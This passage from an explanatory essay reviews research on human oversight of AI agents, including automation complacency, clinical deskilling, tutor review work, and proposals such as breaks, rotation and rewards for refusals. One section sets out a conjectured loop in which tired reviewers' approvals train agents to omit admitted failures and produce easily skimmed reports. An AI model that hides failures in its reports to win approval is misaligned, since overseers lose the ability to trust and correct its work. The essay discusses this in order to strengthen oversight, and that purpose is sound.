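At the invented company, the employee could handle a few randomly chosen refunds each morning without an agent, from complaint to payment. This would also keep the employee familiar with the customer records. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that institutions should require such practice, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The article raises the question of when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, but it offers no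 measurements to answer it.

### Letting trainees see failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of the 24 trainees in their life-support simulation to rare failures of the computer aid. The exposure significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

Seeing an aid fail during training can make people more likely to catch a later failure than a warning alone. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 23 engineering students that a diagnostic aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. In the test afterwards, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid failed to announce another fault soon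 afterwards, 22% and 18% missed it, presumably because the first group had now experienced a failure too.

Then the aid announced a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis. This time 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been inspecting only about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, by contrast, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched no more closely when the aid reported nothing.

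Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested how long the lesson of an early error lasts. Their 88 students used a similar aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had already seen it make this kind of error at the start.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | An earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
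| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, seeing one error made people much less likely to accept the next. The benefit is clear after five correct diagnoses and hard to see after 20, but the groups are too small to establish that it fades. People who had seen an early error checked more of the necessary readings throughout the two hours (97%, compared with 92%).

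Checking did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five seem to have taken in little or nothing of what they saw.

For the invented company, these results suggest at least two kinds of exercise. In one, an agent does something harmful and reports nothing. In the other, it gives a confident but false account of what it did. After each exercise, the trainer should ask what the evidence showed, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. The company could then plant errors in ordinary work to refresh the lesson.

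### Whether people lose their skills

Training people to check work helps little if they no longer know what correct work looks like. Bainbridge predicted that people would lose this knowledge once a machine did the work. Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the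 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points is large, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

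The fall is also hard to interpret because doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance. But if the AI helped and the only other change was a loss of unassisted skill, one would expect the assisted rate to exceed the original one. A difference in patients between the two periods could explain the lower rates both with and without the AI.

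Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
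| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from its results before. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors through every phase. But it does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

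The studies may also have measured different things. The Norwegian doctors gave up the AI, while the Polish doctors knew it would be back within days. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. If something similar happened in Poland, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing skills built over decades, and attention should be easier to restore.

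*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right. It would be premature to tell a company that its overseers will lose their skills within three months, or that they will keep them for several years. The company could find out by occasionally giving overseers cases to solve without an agent and comparing the results over time.

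### What makes oversight a bad job

An employee with enough time and skill may still stop trying if the work seems pointless. In their 2025 co-design workshops, Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science what they would need to oversee an AI grading system well. Participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI made decisions, to contribute meaningfully, and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these answers with a model from work psychology, in which good work is stimulating, lets people become good at it, gives them some control, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands.

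The workshops lasted only a few hours. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months to see how the work develops over time. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Alongside their teaching, the tutors had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. If each tutor reviewed only the minimum for 12 weeks, they would have covered 480 conversations, about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions.

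The tutors generally found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. Their main complaints were that the task was repetitive, that they felt disconnected from the students, and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another.

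In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review.
- A discussion page let them share interesting conversations with other tutors.
- An inbox gave them feedback on their comments.
- A button saved conversations for later.
- A messaging tool let them write to students.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments.

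The filter made the work less monotonous, and the discussion page created what one tutor called "a sense of community". Ratings of how well the tutors could master the task rose for all but one, whose rating stayed the same. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Perhaps the discussion page made them notice the social contact they still lacked.

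Faas and colleagues conclude that if a reviewer's comments don't affect the system's behaviour, an interface cannot make up for that. An interface also cannot set the standard for what the assistant should do. Someone in charge has to set it, or each reviewer will apply a different one.

The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and only about three weeks with the new interface, so it is better evidence of the problems than of how well the solutions work. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The filter lets people choose interesting conversations, which may keep them engaged but leave errors in the dull ones unnoticed. The invented company could let employees choose some of their audits, but it should select most at random. It should also tell employees what happened after each refusal.

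### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and expertise the job requires. Research on vigilance and complacency gives good reason to expect attention to lapse, but the colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether expertise declines. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe it as initial evidence, and reduced connectivity does not establish that people are worse at catching an agent's errors.

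They also suggest that tired overseers could make future agents harder to oversee:

1. An overseer gets tired and approves work without examining it.
2. The developer treats the approval as evidence that the agent did well.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to produce work that people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. Such work is easier to skim, so overseers examine it even less.

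Suppose an agent is asked to delete a set of accounts and misses 40 of them. Tired overseers might approve 60% of reports that admit the failure and 90% of reports that omit it. Training that rewards approval would then favour omitting it, even though nobody intended that. Alert overseers who checked the database would reward the honest report instead.

This loop is a conjecture, though parts of it are plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots more inclined to agree with them, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But Mitchell and colleagues do not show that approvals by tired reviewers have made any agent easier to approve. The loop also depends on how developers train agents. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent progress to training in which software can verify the result, for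 instance by running tests. In such training, a persuasive report is not rewarded if the code fails. The risk is probably greater in areas such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work.

Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence before training on them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. For example, they could use approvals from only those reviewers who have recently caught planted errors. They could also test whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires.

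One objection is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

Whether overseers adapt probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes, because they cannot learn from failures they never discover. Reichenbach's students became more careful after one visible error, and the Norwegian doctors did not measurably lose skill.

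### Breaks, rotation, separate roles and rewards

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several changes to how companies organise oversight. They propose these measures without testing them, and the indirect support for some is better than for others:

| Measure | Best support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Many experiments in which detection falls during a long watch | Reviewing an agent's work differs from watching for brief signals |
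| Rotation | The 1996 experiment, if people rotate into doing the work by hand | A new overseer may not know what the agent has been doing |
| Separate roles | The argument that people check less willingly when they benefit from approval | An outsider may understand the work less well |
| Rewards for justified refusals | The argument that people do more of what their employer rewards | People may refuse good actions to earn the reward |

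The case for **breaks** is the strongest, and they cost little. Like rotation, they can follow a fixed schedule, so they don't rely on people noticing their own fatigue. But breaks can only restore people to how well they performed when fresh, which was already poorly among Anthropic's testers.

Rotation could mean moving an employee from approving refunds to handling them by hand, which would provide both a change of task and practice. Rotating an employee between two sets of agents has less support, because both jobs involve the same kind of checking. The company should avoid changing overseers during a risky task. If it can't, the outgoing employee should tell the incoming one which database the agent is using, what it has changed and what it will do next.

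**Separate roles** are most useful when the overseer has a strong reason to approve. At the invented company, an employee whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly should not also approve the agent's refunds. Separation is less practical for a programmer who uses a coding agent, since the programmer often understands best what the code should do. A second person could review only the changes that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

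**Rewards for refusals** are the easiest to get wrong. If the company paid $20 for refusing a harmful action and nothing for refusing a harmless one, an employee would earn the most by refusing all 22 prompts. Deducting $1 for each mistaken refusal would make refusing profitable on average only when the chance of harm exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. But that would penalise people for reasonable doubts, and the threshold would be far too high for a deletion that could cost $100,000.

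It would be better to judge a refusal by the evidence available at the time. If the employee saw recent orders on an account the agent proposed to delete, refusing was justified even if the account later turned out to be a duplicate. A colleague could judge this from the saved record without knowing the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A company that pays employees by the number of prompts they answer should change that before it starts rewarding refusals.
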